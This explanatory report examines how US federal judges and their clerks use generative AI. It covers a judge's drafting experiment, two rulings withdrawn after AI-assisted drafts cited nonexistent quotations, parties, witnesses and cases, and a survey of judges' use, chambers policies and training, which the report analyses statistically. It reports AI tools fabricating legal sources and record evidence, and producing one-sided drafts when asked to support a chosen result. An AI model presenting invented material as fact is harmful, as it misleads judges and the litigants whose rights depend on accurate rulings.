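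His first prompt asked for findings and conclusions on one claim, that the restriction on paid canvassing around mail ballots was too broad and discouraged free speech. Merlin's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 1,685 summaries covering everything on the site, then used them to write a 12-page answer.

Only two or three of the draft's 12 pages were relevant. The rest dealt with other parts of the election law and with parties who were not challenging this restriction, including some the court had already dismissed. The relevant pages were often superficial. To sue, an organisation has to show that the law harms it in some concrete way. The draft listed the kinds of harm that "many organizational plaintiffs" had shown, without working out which plaintiffs this restriction had harmed.

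Rodriguez traced much of the problem to the way lawyers question witnesses. A canvasser might testify in a single answer about the canvassing restriction, the ID rules for mail ballots and the effect of both on minority voters. The lawyer does not say which claim each part supports, and a witness is not supposed to draw legal conclusions. The transcript may show that a group stopped knocking on doors without connecting this to the First Amendment, so someone who knows the case has to make the connection.

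In the second prompt, Rodriguez identified the provision by section number, gave it a short name, and listed the five plaintiff organisations and the officials they were suing. He asked for examples of witnesses who were confused about the meaning of "physical presence" and "compensation," and for the ways the restriction had limited the organisations' outreach to voters, with as many citations to testimony as possible.

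Rodriguez also stopped asking Merlin for conclusions of law, because it had no legal database and the two sides disagreed about which test the court should apply. The plaintiffs wanted strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a law that limits a constitutional right, and the defendants wanted a more lenient one. Merlin's first draft used strict scrutiny, as Rodriguez had in his own ruling, but he suspected that it did so only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. A judge who checked only whether Merlin had picked the right test would have missed this possible flaw.

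The second answer was 10 pages long and gave specific, accurate examples. Rodriguez called the results impressive. A teachers' union had replaced much of its canvassing with texts, letters and phone calls, and a retirees' group had stopped setting up information tables while mail ballots were out. One witness worried that even offering tea or coffee might count as compensation. A state official acknowledged that he would need more research to say whether a meal would count.

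The improvement is real, but Rodriguez assumed much of the answer in the second prompt by asking how the restriction had limited the plaintiffs' speech, not whether it had. He also did not ask for evidence on the other side. This was harmless in a test run after the ruling, but a judge who wrote the same prompt in a live case before weighing the evidence would probably get a good draft for the plaintiffs and might not notice what was missing. Even with these instructions, three of the seven examples of reduced outreach that Rodriguez prints concern groups not on his list of plaintiffs, so someone would still have had to decide whether they belonged in the findings.

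Rodriguez told Bloomberg Law that with AI his chambers could have issued a checked ruling in two months instead of ten. The two-month figure is his estimate, since the test covered only the facts for part of the ruling. He also wrote the successful prompt after months of work on the case, when he knew which words had confused the witnesses and which organisations mattered. A judge new to the case would have to learn much of that before writing as good a prompt.

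Merlin had added newer models by the time Rodriguez published his article, so the irrelevant pages in the first draft are weak evidence of what a current model would write. The one-sided prompt is a more lasting problem, because a better model could make the resulting draft more persuasive.

Rodriguez wrote in 2025 that he did not use generative AI to draft orders or findings for filing, and would not for the time being. By April 2026 he had changed his practice. He told Wu that he sometimes has AI draft the ruling after he has decided the case, in areas of law he knows particularly well. This is consistent with the article, which predicted that the tools would improve.

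### The New Jersey opinion

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal district court in New Jersey issued an opinion refusing to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix, a drug company. Three weeks later, the company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in the opinion. The chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee listed the errors in a letter asking Neals for an explanation (Grassley, 2025).

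The opinion quoted earlier court decisions that did not contain the quoted words. It said other courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed. It also attributed two quotations to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making, including a statement that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing." The invented statements were especially serious errors because the lawsuit was about what the company had told investors.

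The day after the lawyers' letter, Neals had the opinion removed from the docket, the court's public list of filings in a case. In August he issued a new opinion, in which he again refused to dismiss the case. Grassley complained that it didn't mention the withdrawn version. Neals replied that a footnote did, though the footnote he quotes mentions only a "preliminary draft" and not AI.

According to Neals, a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. This broke the rules of his chambers and the law school. Every draft was supposed to go through several levels of review, including a citation check, but someone had posted an early draft that had not gone through them.

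Legal research with ChatGPT explains the false quotations from court decisions and the wrong outcomes. It explains the invented company statements less well, since legal research doesn't require asking what the defendants told investors. ChatGPT may also have summarised the allegations or written some of the text, or a person may have misquoted the documents. In any case, a judge describing this incident in the survey could have ticked only "conduct legal research" for others in chambers, even though the errors ended up in a ruling.

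Neals had told staff orally not to use generative AI for research or drafting. He then put the ban in writing and strengthened the review of opinions. The written ban removes any doubt about the rule, but this intern had already ignored two bans. Better review is more likely to prevent a repeat, because it also catches mistakes by people who break the rules.

### The Mississippi orders

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate issued an emergency order, known as a temporary restraining order, that paused a 2025 Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and colleges. According to a separate letter from Grassley (2025), the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted the law and made factual statements that the record did not support. It also relied on written testimony from four people who appeared nowhere in the case.

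The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later, and Wingate replaced the order the next day. When they asked him to explain and to keep the original on the public docket, he called the errors "clerical" and wrote that no further explanation was warranted. Grassley contrasted this with another case assigned to Wingate, in which a magistrate judge had just required a lawyer to explain under oath how nonexistent citations got into a brief.

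In October, Wingate explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket, and that, again, someone had posted an unreviewed early draft. He wrote that by "clerical" he had meant that staff failed to confirm information, not that the core legal reasoning was wrong. That is hard to accept in the case of the four witnesses, because a judge grants a restraining order based on evidence, and some of the evidence this order cited did not exist.

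Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff must also print all cited cases from Westlaw and attach them to the final draft. The printouts would expose an invented case, but the errors listed in Grassley's letter concerned the parties, the statute and the evidence, so the printouts would not have exposed any of them. The second clerk could catch such errors by checking the draft against the record as well as the printouts.

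The two judges' letters are very similar. Both include the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed," perhaps because both letters went through the courts' administrative office. Neither judge explains how an unreviewed draft was issued under his or her name, although both blame that failure more than the AI. On 31 July 2025, after both rulings, the office issued its first guidance recommending that staff verify all AI output, according to its director (Conrad, 2025).

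In the Mississippi case, Wingate later issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law for longer than a restraining order can. On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, which had also commented on Rodriguez's use of AI, vacated the injunction and reassigned the case to a new judge. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that Wingate's orders had cited fabricated parties and quotations and a nonexistent case. The teachers' federation and its fellow plaintiffs thus lost the protection they had won, fifteen months after the restraining order.

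In both cases, lawyers for the losing side found the errors. They knew the record and had good reason to read the ruling closely. A person without a lawyer might not notice that an order misquotes a statute, and if the defendant never responds, there may be nobody to check the order. Other incidents have therefore probably gone unnoticed.

### Is writing part of deciding?

Judges who draft with AI mainly want to save time. Patterson told Wu that editing a draft and adding facts and case law is always quicker than starting from scratch. Bloomberg Law reports that Magistrate Judge Goddard uses AI for the first drafts of some orders. Supporters of AI hope it will ease backlogs in courts that are short of judges and staff. Delay does harm because parties who wait ten months for a ruling may spend that time under a law that the judge will strike down.

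Routine orders are the easiest case for AI drafting. If both sides ask to postpone a deadline because a witness is ill, the judge can give the tool the new date and have it draft an order granting the request, adapted from the wording chambers normally uses. Someone can check the names, case number and date in a minute. One very optimistic judge in the survey saw potential for AI in short, common orders like this, and another hoped it could generate "skeleton drafts" from templates. But an ordinary template that copies the parties' names from the docket would produce much the same order without any risk of inventing a party.

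AI is more useful for longer passages that are mostly descriptive. Bloomberg Law reported in March 2026 that federal judges were exploring its use for procedural histories and jury instructions. Procedural histories are fairly safe because each motion and ruling can be checked against the docket. Jury instructions need more care because jurors can't tell when an instruction misstates the law.

The main objection to having AI draft the reasoning is that writing is part of deciding. A judge may feel sure of a result and then find, while writing out the reasons, that they do not support it. In the case of the warehouse worker who reported a safety problem, the judge may plan to rule for the employer because the manager who fired her did not know about the report. Writing that down requires the judge to look for evidence to cite, and the judge may find an email showing that the manager did know.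 An AI tool that missed the email could write a fluent paragraph for the employer in which every citation is correct.

Several responding judges allow AI for other work but not for writing rulings. One lets clerks use it for research but does not let it "reason or write for us." Another encourages AI use but has a firm policy against letting it generate the content of orders and opinions.

The objection is weaker because many judges don't write their own first drafts. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, told the ABA Journal in *Who or what is to blame* that most judges discuss each issue with a law clerk, have the clerk write a draft that reflects how they want to rule, and then edit it, often extensively. If that is acceptable, the objection can't be that judges must write every sentence themselves.

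But a clerk who writes a draft also thinks about the case. If the argument for the judge's preferred result doesn't work, a good clerk tells the judge. A language model can raise objections too, but a judge who asks only for a draft supporting a result is likely to get one. In his second prompt, Rodriguez asked how the law had limited speech, and none of the examples he prints from the answer is a counterexample. How much this matters depends on how often writing changes a judge's mind, which we can't tell from the examples judges give.

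Rodriguez decides the case before he has AI draft the ruling, which reduces the risk that the tool will steer his decision. This does not replace the check that writing the ruling himself would provide, because he has already settled on the result. He also requires that he know the area of law well, which probably helps more, since an expert is more likely to notice when a smooth paragraph skips a step in the reasoning.

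He also suggests using AI to verify a completed draft or question its accuracy. In the warehouse case, a judge could give the tool the finished opinion and the exhibits and ask for evidence that the manager knew about the report. This saves less time because someone in chambers still has to write the opinion. But if the tool's objection is wrong, the judge loses only the few minutes it takes to check.

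## Use by law clerks and the rules judges set

Law clerks do much of the research and first drafting in federal chambers, so a judge's own use of AI is only part of the AI use behind a ruling. One judge wrote that AI tools are "predominately used by law clerks." Another expected use to "trickle up" as new clerks with a good grasp of AI arrive.

The researchers gave the judges the checklist of fourteen tasks a second time, asking about "other individuals in your chambers." Of the 108 who answered, 45% said these people don't use AI in their work, while 50.9% had said they don't use it themselves. For nearly every task, judges reported somewhat more use by others than by themselves.

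### Judges answering for their staff

The researchers asked judges about their clerks' AI use, a method called proxy reporting, so they didn't need a separate survey of clerks. But the answers are only as accurate as the judges' knowledge. Jaitley and colleagues expect judges to miss AI use more often than they report use that didn't happen. Until recently nobody in chambers used AI, and a judge may not have noticed the change. Judge Neals, whose intern used ChatGPT without telling anyone, could have answered in good faith that his staff used no AI. The undercount is probably worst in chambers that ban AI, because anyone who breaks the rule has a reason to hide it.

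Some judges may also have reported use that they only assumed. One described only what staff are allowed to do, writing that under the chambers policy "they may use it in the same way that I do." A judge who likes AI could easily assume that the clerks like it too.

The checklist had no box for "I don't know" or for judges without staff. Two judges ticked "Other" to say that they didn't know or weren't certain, and a third began a reply with "If they use it." One judge without staff explained this under "Other." Excluding the judges who had no staff or said they didn't know would change the 45% by about three percentage points at most. It is harder to tell how many unsure judges ticked "They don't use AI in their work" as the option closest to what they believed.

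The comparison between judges and staff is also uneven, because each judge answered once for themselves and once for everyone else in chambers. Suppose every judge and clerk had the same 30% chance of using AI for legal research, and each decided independently. At least one clerk would then use it in 51% of chambers with two clerks, but the judges reported 39.8%. The reported figure is probably lower because clerks in the same chambers behave alike under the same rules, or because the judges don't know about all of the use. Clerks might also use AI for research less than judges do, though that would be surprising.

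Jaitley and colleagues call the AI use of judges and their staff "highly correlated," but their evidence is two sets of bars with similar heights. The bars would look the same even if the judges who research with AI were mostly not the ones whose clerks do. To show a correlation, the researchers would have to match each judge's answer about their own use with the same judge's answer about staff use. They did match judges' answers about their own use at work and outside it, and found a moderate association, but they report no such test for judges and staff. A correlation is still plausible, though some of it would come from having the same person answer both questions.

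### What the policy labels mean

The survey also covered each judge's policy on AI use by people in chambers. The last column gives one rule that a judge with that label described in the comments.

| Policy | Judges | Share | One judge's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 8 | 7.4% | Only in Westlaw or Lexis, and only to summarise large volumes of material |
| Permitted | 28 | 25.9% | Clerks may research with AI, but it may not reason or write for them |
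| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 19 | 17.6% | Only as a research tool, with independent checks of the sources |
| Formally prohibited | 22 | 20.4% | Clerks may use Westlaw's AI for legal research but for nothing else |
| No official policy | 26 | 24.1% | Staff may research with Westlaw or Lexis products but not draft |
| No one works in my chambers | 5 | 4.6% | |

The labels are a poor guide to the rules. Four judges with four different labels allow AI for research, and at least three of them forbid it for writing. The judge who formally prohibits AI lets clerks use it for legal research, while the judge who permits and encourages AI apparently does not.

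"Formally prohibited" also covers several other rules. One judge in this category bans all AI. Another bans it for case-related work but would let staff use it to write a birthday poem. A third forbids all generative AI until the courts' administrative office gives clear directions, and is meanwhile learning from a colleague who is testing it.

Judges with no official policy may still restrict how their clerks use AI. One judge in this group doesn't allow staff to draft court documents or conduct legal analysis with it. Another leaves the choice of tool to the user, as long as the result is correct.

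In a footnote, Jaitley and colleagues concede that the option "discouraged but not formally prohibited" was ambiguous, and suggest that "Prohibited but no formal policy" would have been clearer. It would have been, but it would not have accurately described many of the judges who chose the original. Of the nine who commented, five described uses they allow, such as summarising hearings or anything for which a clerk gets special permission. Asking judges which of the fourteen tasks they allow would have worked better than any single label.

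The ambiguity affects two of the paper's headline figures. The first, that 41.7% of judges have no official policy, includes judges who discourage AI as well as those who chose the "no official policy" label. But a judge can discourage AI officially, and some of the comments describe definite limits. The second is that one in three judges permit AI, which Bloomberg Government reported as a third allowing their staff to use it. This is too low, because at least ten judges besides the 36 who chose one of the two "permitted" labels described some AI use in casework that they allow. That brings the total to at least 46 of 108, or 43%. The true share is probably higher, since most judges who chose the other labels left no comment.

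About 49 judges said their staff use no AI, but only 22 formally prohibit it and five have no staff. At least 22 judges therefore have staff who are not formally banned from using AI but, as far as the judge knows, don't use it.

### Research yes, writing no

In their comments, judges most often distinguish between using AI for research and using it for writing. About a dozen of the 40 judges who commented on their policy allow AI for legal research or for learning the basics of an unfamiliar field, usually on condition that someone verifies the result. Several rule out AI for drafting orders and opinions, and none describes a clerk using it for that. A few forbid using AI for research too.

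The line between research and drafting makes sense as a way to leave the reasoning to people, but it is hard to maintain in practice. A clerk might ask Westlaw's AI whether the judge may extend a missed deadline without good cause, then copy two sentences of the answer into a memo, which still counts as research. If the judge agrees with the memo and the clerk turns it into an order, those sentences end up in the ruling, although nobody asked AI to draft it. One judge in the survey addresses this by telling clerks that AI is a starting point and that any work they submit must reflect their own efforts. A ban on copying AI text into memos would be more specific.

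The comments also describe two kinds of penalty. In one chambers, AI is permitted but citing hallucinated cases or nonexistent law is "a terminable offense," which gives clerks a strong reason to check the cases. In another, a judge with strict restrictions wrote that anyone caught using AI would probably lose the job. That gives a clerk who has already used AI a strong reason not to mention it, so the judge may not know which draft needs a closer look. A third judge permits AI "with disclosure and permission," so clerks who follow the rule will tell the judge about their use.

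### Tools and training

Some policies depend partly on which AI tools chambers can get. One judge who discourages AI wrote, "We don't have access to AI through our district administrators." A judge who encourages it was still waiting for approved tools, which only certain judges or districts had under a pilot program. Another had no official policy but was the only person in chambers with official access.

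Three months after the survey, the judiciary had not decided whether to enable generative AI in its legal research products. The Judicial Conference of the United States (2026), the national policymaking body for the federal courts, recorded in its March proceedings that one of its committees was consulting five others on the question. The director of the courts' administrative office had asked for the review, and the budget committee was discussing the long-term cost. This helps explain why some judges lacked AI features that the judiciary's contract with Thomson Reuters offered as an option.

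While a court has yet to supply AI tools, a clerk whose judge permits AI may turn to a public chatbot, which is less safe for confidential case material. Katherine Forrest, a retired federal judge, said in Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* that many courts cannot approve AI because they lack the money for vetted tools or dedicated IT staff. Her impression was that a shrinking minority of judges were still exploring public tools such as ChatGPT, but clerks may differ.

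Training is uneven too. Of the 108 judges who answered, 42 (38.9%) recalled court administration offering them AI training, and 31 of those (73.8%) attended. Another 49 said they had not been offered any, and 17 were not sure. Jaitley and colleagues conclude that there is unmet demand for training. Several comments support this, including one that reads, in full, "We need training." The judge who threatened to dismiss staff for using AI was open to allowing it if the team had training.

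However, the attendance rate probably overstates demand, because judges are more likely to remember a course they took than an offer they ignored. If all 17 unsure judges had received an offer and skipped it, the rate would fall from 74% to 53%. The question covered only the judge's own training, so the survey has no figure for clerks, who do more of the research and may need training more.

Judges have organised some training themselves. Law360 reported that the consortium Rodriguez co-founded, which is closed to vendors, had 325 members and held an open forum about once a quarter where judges could ask each other questions. The National Center for State Courts knew of no state court system that requires AI training for judges, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). New Jersey's state courts do offer training to everyone who uses their internal AI tool,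 which grew from 11 pilot users in early 2025 to more than 2,000.

### The interim guidance

Judges set their chambers policies under national guidance that the administrative office sent to the whole judiciary on 31 July 2025. A task force of judges, court executives, and technology and chambers staff wrote the guidance for judges and everyone who works for them. The office has not published the text, so the main public source on it is the letter its director, Conrad, sent to the Senate in October 2025.

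By his account, the guidance:

- cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases, and urges extreme caution on novel legal questions
- recommends that users review and independently verify everything AI produces
- reminds users, and those who approve the use, that they are accountable for the work
- recommends considering whether to disclose AI use, and to whom
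- encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use locally approved tools

Most of the guidance is advice, and Conrad describes the whole as "general, non-technical suggestions." It is meant to allow experiments with AI while the judiciary works out a permanent policy. His summary does not rule out AI drafting, so judges who forbid it are setting a stricter rule than the national one. A judge who decides a motion and then has AI write up the reasons could argue that the core function stayed with the judge. That argument depends on whether writing is part of deciding, which the guidance, as Conrad describes it, does not settle.

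Accountability matters most for clerks' work because a judge who lets clerks use AI is responsible for what they do with it, even without having seen the tool's output. Schlegel told Axios that an order needs extra care because "if there's something wrong in it, that's the law."

The disclosure advice does not specify who should disclose AI use, or to whom. Telling the judge that a memo began with an AI answer helps the judge decide what to check, while telling the parties would also let them challenge the answer. The survey did not cover either kind of disclosure.

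Rodriguez told Law360, "There are no standards right now," and said nobody was giving judges guidance. Taken literally, that conflicts with Conrad's letter, but Rodriguez and Conrad were describing different needs. Advice to verify everything doesn't tell a court which product to buy or whether a clerk may upload a sealed exhibit to it. Those decisions fall to the 94 federal districts, each with its own IT department, and then to individual judges. The judge who wrote about waiting for clear directions from the administrative office did so in December 2025, more than four months after the guidance went out.

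### The task force in 2026

The permanent policy was still not ready in September 2026, when the task force's chair, federal appeals judge Sidney Thomas, spoke after a meeting of the Judicial Conference. According to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report, the 24-member group had identified more than 60 issues, including information security, ethics training, probation and costs. It had made 30 recommendations, one of which became the July 2025 guidance. Thomas expected further proposals within the next year, which would then go to the Judicial Conference.

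He also described AI use that the survey could not have picked up, because it happens in court offices outside the judges' chambers. People without lawyers filed 49% of appeals in the Ninth Circuit, the largest federal appeals court, in the previous year, and many of them write by hand. The court has used AI to turn those papers into readable text, a use two judges in the survey had hoped for. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against their formatting and procedural rules. Jeffrey Sutton, the Sixth Circuit's chief judge, explained that the tool flags the problem without rejecting the appeal, and the court's staff ask the person to file again.

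These are good tasks for AI because mistakes are fairly easy to correct. If the software wrongly flags a missing page, someone can check the filing. A misread word in a handwritten complaint is more serious because it could change the allegation, but someone can still check the original.

A separate effort to write rules on AI evidence has gone more slowly. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, reported that in May 2026 the judiciary's advisers put off action while they studied a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and organised a symposium. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, partly because of disagreement over how to define AI. Evidence rules govern what lawyers can put before a court, so shelving the project would not change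 what clerks may do in chambers.

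## Differences between bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appellate judges

Jaitley and colleagues break down the survey results by type of judge for five subjects: how often judges use AI at work, how often they use it privately, training, chambers policy, and outlook on AI in the courts. They don't do this for the tasks judges use AI for, so the published results don't show whether magistrate judges, for example, draft with AI more than district judges do.

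### How often each kind of judge uses AI

The table classes each judge by the product he or she uses most often at work.

| Kind of judge | Replies | Daily or weekly | Monthly or rarely | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 31 | 10 (32%) | 10 (32%) | 11 (35%) |
| Magistrate | 32 | 7 (22%) | 13 (41%) | 12 (38%) |
| District | 43 | 6 (14%) | 17 (40%) | 20 (47%) |
| Court of appeals | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
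| All | 112 | 25 (22%) | 44 (39%) | 43 (38%) |

The paper's text gives percentages for bankruptcy, magistrate and district judges, and the appeals judges' answers follow by subtraction. The 43 responding judges who had never used a listed product were 11 bankruptcy, 12 magistrate and 20 district judges, so all six appeals judges had used at least one. Of the 19 weekly users, 17 were in the three larger groups, so the other two were appeals judges. None of the six was a daily user.

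Bankruptcy judges lead in using AI at least once a week, but magistrate judges lead in daily use. Jaitley and colleagues correctly call the magistrate judges' 12.5% "a much higher percentage" than the others', but the six daily users are four magistrate judges, one bankruptcy judge and one district judge. Magistrate Judge Porcelli, who used AI in the middle of a hearing, described himself at a conference as "a little bit of a power user compared to others," according to Bloomberg Law. If one or two judges like him had been too busy to reply to the survey, the lead in daily use would have shrunk or nearly disappeared.

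Twenty of 31 bankruptcy judges and 20 of 32 magistrate judges had used a listed product at all, compared with 23 of 43 district judges. These totals include four judges who only emailed to say that they don't use AI. They must be one bankruptcy judge, two magistrate judges and one district judge, because the later questions have that many fewer replies from each group. Without them, exactly a third of both bankruptcy and magistrate judges had never used a listed product, compared with 45% of district judges.

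### Testing the largest gap

Among the three bigger groups, the largest gap in regular use is between bankruptcy judges (32%) and district judges (14%). Even if both groups used AI equally often, random samples of 31 and 43 judges would rarely produce identical percentages. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large.

The test assumes there is no real difference between the two groups. The best estimate of their common rate is then the rate for both groups together, 16 of 74 judges, or 21.6%. With that rate and these group sizes, the gap between two random samples would typically be about 9.7 percentage points (the standard error). The actual gap is 18.3 points, and dividing it by 9.7 gives a z-score of about 1.9.

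By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if its z-score is at least 1.96 from zero, because chance alone would produce such a score only 5% of the time. This gap falls just short, since chance alone would produce one at least this large about 6% of the time. The z-score is an approximation that is less accurate with small counts. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly, gives about 9%.

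The 1.96 threshold is a convention, and a result just below it isn't evidence that the groups are the same. The data are compatible with anything from no difference to one of nearly 38 points. One more weekly user among the 31 bankruptcy judges would have raised the z-score to about 2.2, and one fewer would have lowered it to 1.6. The finding supports only tentative conclusions because it depends on whether one judge answered "weekly" or "monthly".

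The calculation also overstates the evidence for a difference, because it tests the largest of three gaps, picked after the results were known. With three pairs of groups to compare, the chance that at least one pair crosses the threshold by luck is more than one in ten. Testing all three groups together avoids this problem. If they all used AI equally often, differences as large as these in weekly or daily use would still appear about 17% of the time.

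The evidence for a difference in non-use is even weaker. The share who had never used a listed product was 11 percentage points higher among district judges than among bankruptcy judges, but the z-score is just under 1. Bloomberg Government accurately reported that nearly half of the surveyed district judges never use AI tools at work. The survey doesn't establish that district judges are unusually resistant to AI, though a reader could easily infer this from the report.

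### The six appeals judges

All six appeals judges in the table had used an AI tool, and two of them (33.3%) used one weekly or daily. Both rates are the highest in the table, though the second is only slightly above the bankruptcy judges' 32.3%. Bloomberg Government named bankruptcy and magistrate judges as the most frequent users, and was right to disregard the appeals judges because there were only six.

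If one appeals judge had answered differently, the group's percentage would have changed by 17 points. Jaitley and colleagues calculate a margin of error of 39.4 points for a result of 50% in this group, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 89%. They describe the appeals results as anecdotal.

That margin accounts only for chance, and 45 of the 51 appeals judges invited did not answer. The share of the 51 who had ever used a listed product could be anywhere from 12%, if none of those 45 had, to 100%, if all of them had. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about why the 45 did not answer, and the 51 are only some of the 177 appeals judges. The six replies therefore don't show how common AI use is among appeals judges, or even that it is high.

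### Training, policy and outlook

The later questions have replies from 30 bankruptcy judges, 30 magistrate judges and 42 district judges.

| | Bankruptcy | Magistrate | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended AI training | 11 (37%) | 12 (40%) | 7 (17%) |
| Permits AI in chambers, with or without encouraging it | 9 (30%) | 12 (40%) | 14 (33%) |
| Formally prohibits it | 2 (7%) | 8 (27%) | 11 (26%) |
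| Has no official policy | 10 (33%) | 7 (23%) | 6 (14%) |
| Optimistic about AI in the judiciary | 12 (40%) | 14 (47%) | 17 (40%) |
| Neutral | 3 (10%) | 7 (23%) | 5 (12%) |
| Concerned | 15 (50%) | 9 (30%) | 20 (48%) |

The groups differed most clearly in training. Magistrate judges were more than twice as likely as district judges to have attended a course, a statistically significant difference when those two groups are compared alone (z = 2.2). But in a test of all three groups together, chance would produce differences this large about 6% of the time.

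District judges were less likely than other judges to remember being offered training, and less likely to attend if they did. Twelve remembered an offer and seven of them attended, compared with 24 of the 30 bankruptcy, magistrate and appellate judges who remembered one. Another ten district judges weren't sure whether their court had offered any training.

Bankruptcy judges were the least likely to ban AI in chambers. Only two formally prohibit it, compared with about a quarter of magistrate and district judges. Differences this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. A third of bankruptcy judges have no official policy, so those who don't ban AI haven't necessarily approved it. Bankruptcy judges were also the least likely to say they permit AI, though by a margin of only a few judges.

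Magistrate judges differ widely on AI, making up five of the eight judges who permit and encourage it and eight of the 22 who formally prohibit it. Of the six appeals judges, three have no official policy, one permits AI and one formally prohibits it.

Jaitley and colleagues report that judges were almost evenly split between optimism and concern about AI. In the three larger groups, 43 judges were very or somewhat optimistic, 44 were very or somewhat concerned, and 15 were neutral. Magistrate judges were the most optimistic group and the only one with more optimistic than concerned judges. However, they were only very slightly more optimistic than the other groups, and differed mainly in choosing "neutral" over "somewhat concerned" or "very concerned." Differences in concern this large would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

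The optimistic and concerned judges also agree more than their labels suggest. A very optimistic judge wrote that "when used properly AI can be of enormous benefit to the court," and a somewhat concerned one wrote that "if used properly it could be of huge benefit." Both thought safeguards were inadequate. The optimist called the judiciary "woefully behind" on safe AI protocols, tools and training, while the concerned judge had seen many false citations in filings. They may disagree more about whether the courts will manage AI well than about the technology itself.

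Judges can be concerned about AI in the courts and still use it. Half of the bankruptcy judges were concerned, although bankruptcy judges were the most likely of the three larger groups to use AI weekly and rarely ban it. Several judges worried about lawyers and people without lawyers filing AI-written papers, which need not stop a judge from using Westlaw's AI every week. The researchers asked about AI's "potential for the judiciary" in general, so the answers combine views on judges' use of AI with views on everyone else's.

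### Possible explanations

Jaitley and colleagues don't explain why the kinds of judge differ, and some of the differences may be chance. What follows is conjecture.

Large caseloads might push bankruptcy judges toward AI. One respondent had 3,500 to 5,500 cases open at once and was probably a bankruptcy judge, since bankruptcy courts handle very many cases, many of them routine. But the researchers removed identifying details, so the judge's court can't be confirmed, and the judge mentioned the caseload to explain why invented citations might slip through, not as a reason to use AI.

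Staffing is a more promising explanation. Bankruptcy and magistrate judges usually have fewer law clerks than district judges, so they may do more of their own research and have more chances to try an AI tool. A district judge who answers "never" may have clerks who do the searching. If so, clerks in district judges' chambers should use AI more than the judges report using it themselves. The researchers published the answers about other people in chambers only for all judges together, but they could check this by breaking those answers down by type of judge.

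A small staff could also explain why many bankruptcy judges have no official policy, since a judge with one clerk can settle the matter in conversation. This explanation fits magistrate judges less well, because they also tend to have few clerks but ban AI about as often as district judges do.

Access to AI tools probably matters too, because the pilot program had given approved tools only to certain judges or districts. In a group of about 30 judges, a few from pilot districts could noticeably raise the group's figures, and the difference would then be due to district rather than type of judge.

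Training could help explain why district judges use AI less, since a course may make a judge more willing to try it. But judges who already use AI may also be more willing to attend a course. The published results don't show whether the judges who attended were the ones who use AI.

### Private use and use at work

Judges' private use of AI predicts their use of it at work better than the kind of court they sit on does. Jaitley and colleagues compared 108 judges' answers about private and work use and found a moderate association (Cramér's V = 0.355, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

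The calculation starts with a table of 25 cells, one for each combination of the five frequencies of AI use at work and the five outside work. It then compares the number of judges in each cell with the number expected if the two habits were unrelated. For example, of the 108 judges, 28 never use AI outside work and 39 never use it at work. If there were no link, about ten judges would have answered "never" to both questions, but 22 did.

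The chi-squared statistic is calculated by squaring each such gap, dividing it by the expected number, and adding up the results across the whole table. Here it is about 54. The largest possible value for 108 judges and a table of this shape is 432, and Cramér's V is the square root of 54/432.

The paper gives a p-value of 0.0000043, which means that if the habits were unrelated, an association this strong would appear about four times in a million. That figure is too precise for these data. The usual test commonly requires an expected count of at least five in most cells, but 108 judges across 25 cells average 4.3 per cell. Based on the published totals, 14 of the cells have an expected count below five.

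The link between private and work use is still very likely to be real, because it also appears in a much simpler comparison. Of the 28 judges who never use AI privately, 22 (79%) never use it at work, compared with 17 (21%) of the 80 who use it privately at least occasionally. That gap is far larger than any between kinds of judge, and it doesn't depend on table cells containing very few judges. It also shows that judges who use AI privately are more likely to use it at work. Cramér's V doesn't show the direction of the association, because it is calculated without regard to the order of categories such as "daily" and "never".

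The judges' private uses were mostly ordinary, such as planning trips, choosing restaurants, fixing appliances and writing poems for special occasions. One judge who uses ChatGPT every day for teaching, writing a book and personal matters said these uses were generally similar to those at work. For someone like that, the habit may carry over from home to work or from work to home, or a general interest in technology could explain both.

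Some judges keep their work and personal use of AI separate. One uses AI every day to answer passing questions but wrote, "I do not ever use AI to work on my cases." The judge who would consider resigning over hallucinated citations is happy to ask AI about Malawian history or a football team's starting lineup. Six judges use a listed product at work but no AI privately. Westlaw may account for some of them, since few people research case law outside work.

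### AI in the appeals courts' clerks' offices

Evidence of AI use in the appeals courts is better for administrative staff than for judges. The staff of a clerk's office, who receive and process filings for the whole court, are separate from the law clerks in judges' chambers.

This processing includes the Ninth Circuit's transcription of handwritten appeals and the three circuits' automated checks of filings, which Judge Thomas described in September 2026. According to InternetUA, Thomas said the transcription saves staff time and improves access to justice, because the court can read and understand what people without lawyers have sent.

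Automated checks of filings are older than these reports. Siffert, Connors and Rubin wrote in *A Simple Way Courts Can Help Attys Avoid AI Hallucinations* (2025) that several federal appeals courts had introduced programs in recent years to check briefs against the national rules for appeals and the courts' own local rules. Some of that work may not need generative AI, since ordinary software can count the words in a brief or look for a missing section. Formatting checks also don't show whether the cases cited in a brief exist.

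Bloomberg Law's *US Courts Cautiously Experiment With AI to Speed Up Their Work* reported in April 2025, before the survey, that judges, clerks and other court staff were trying AI for routine administrative tasks. In the survey, transcription and the management of case files and administrative tasks together made up only 4.5% (five of 110). The two findings are compatible because much of this work happens outside judges' chambers.

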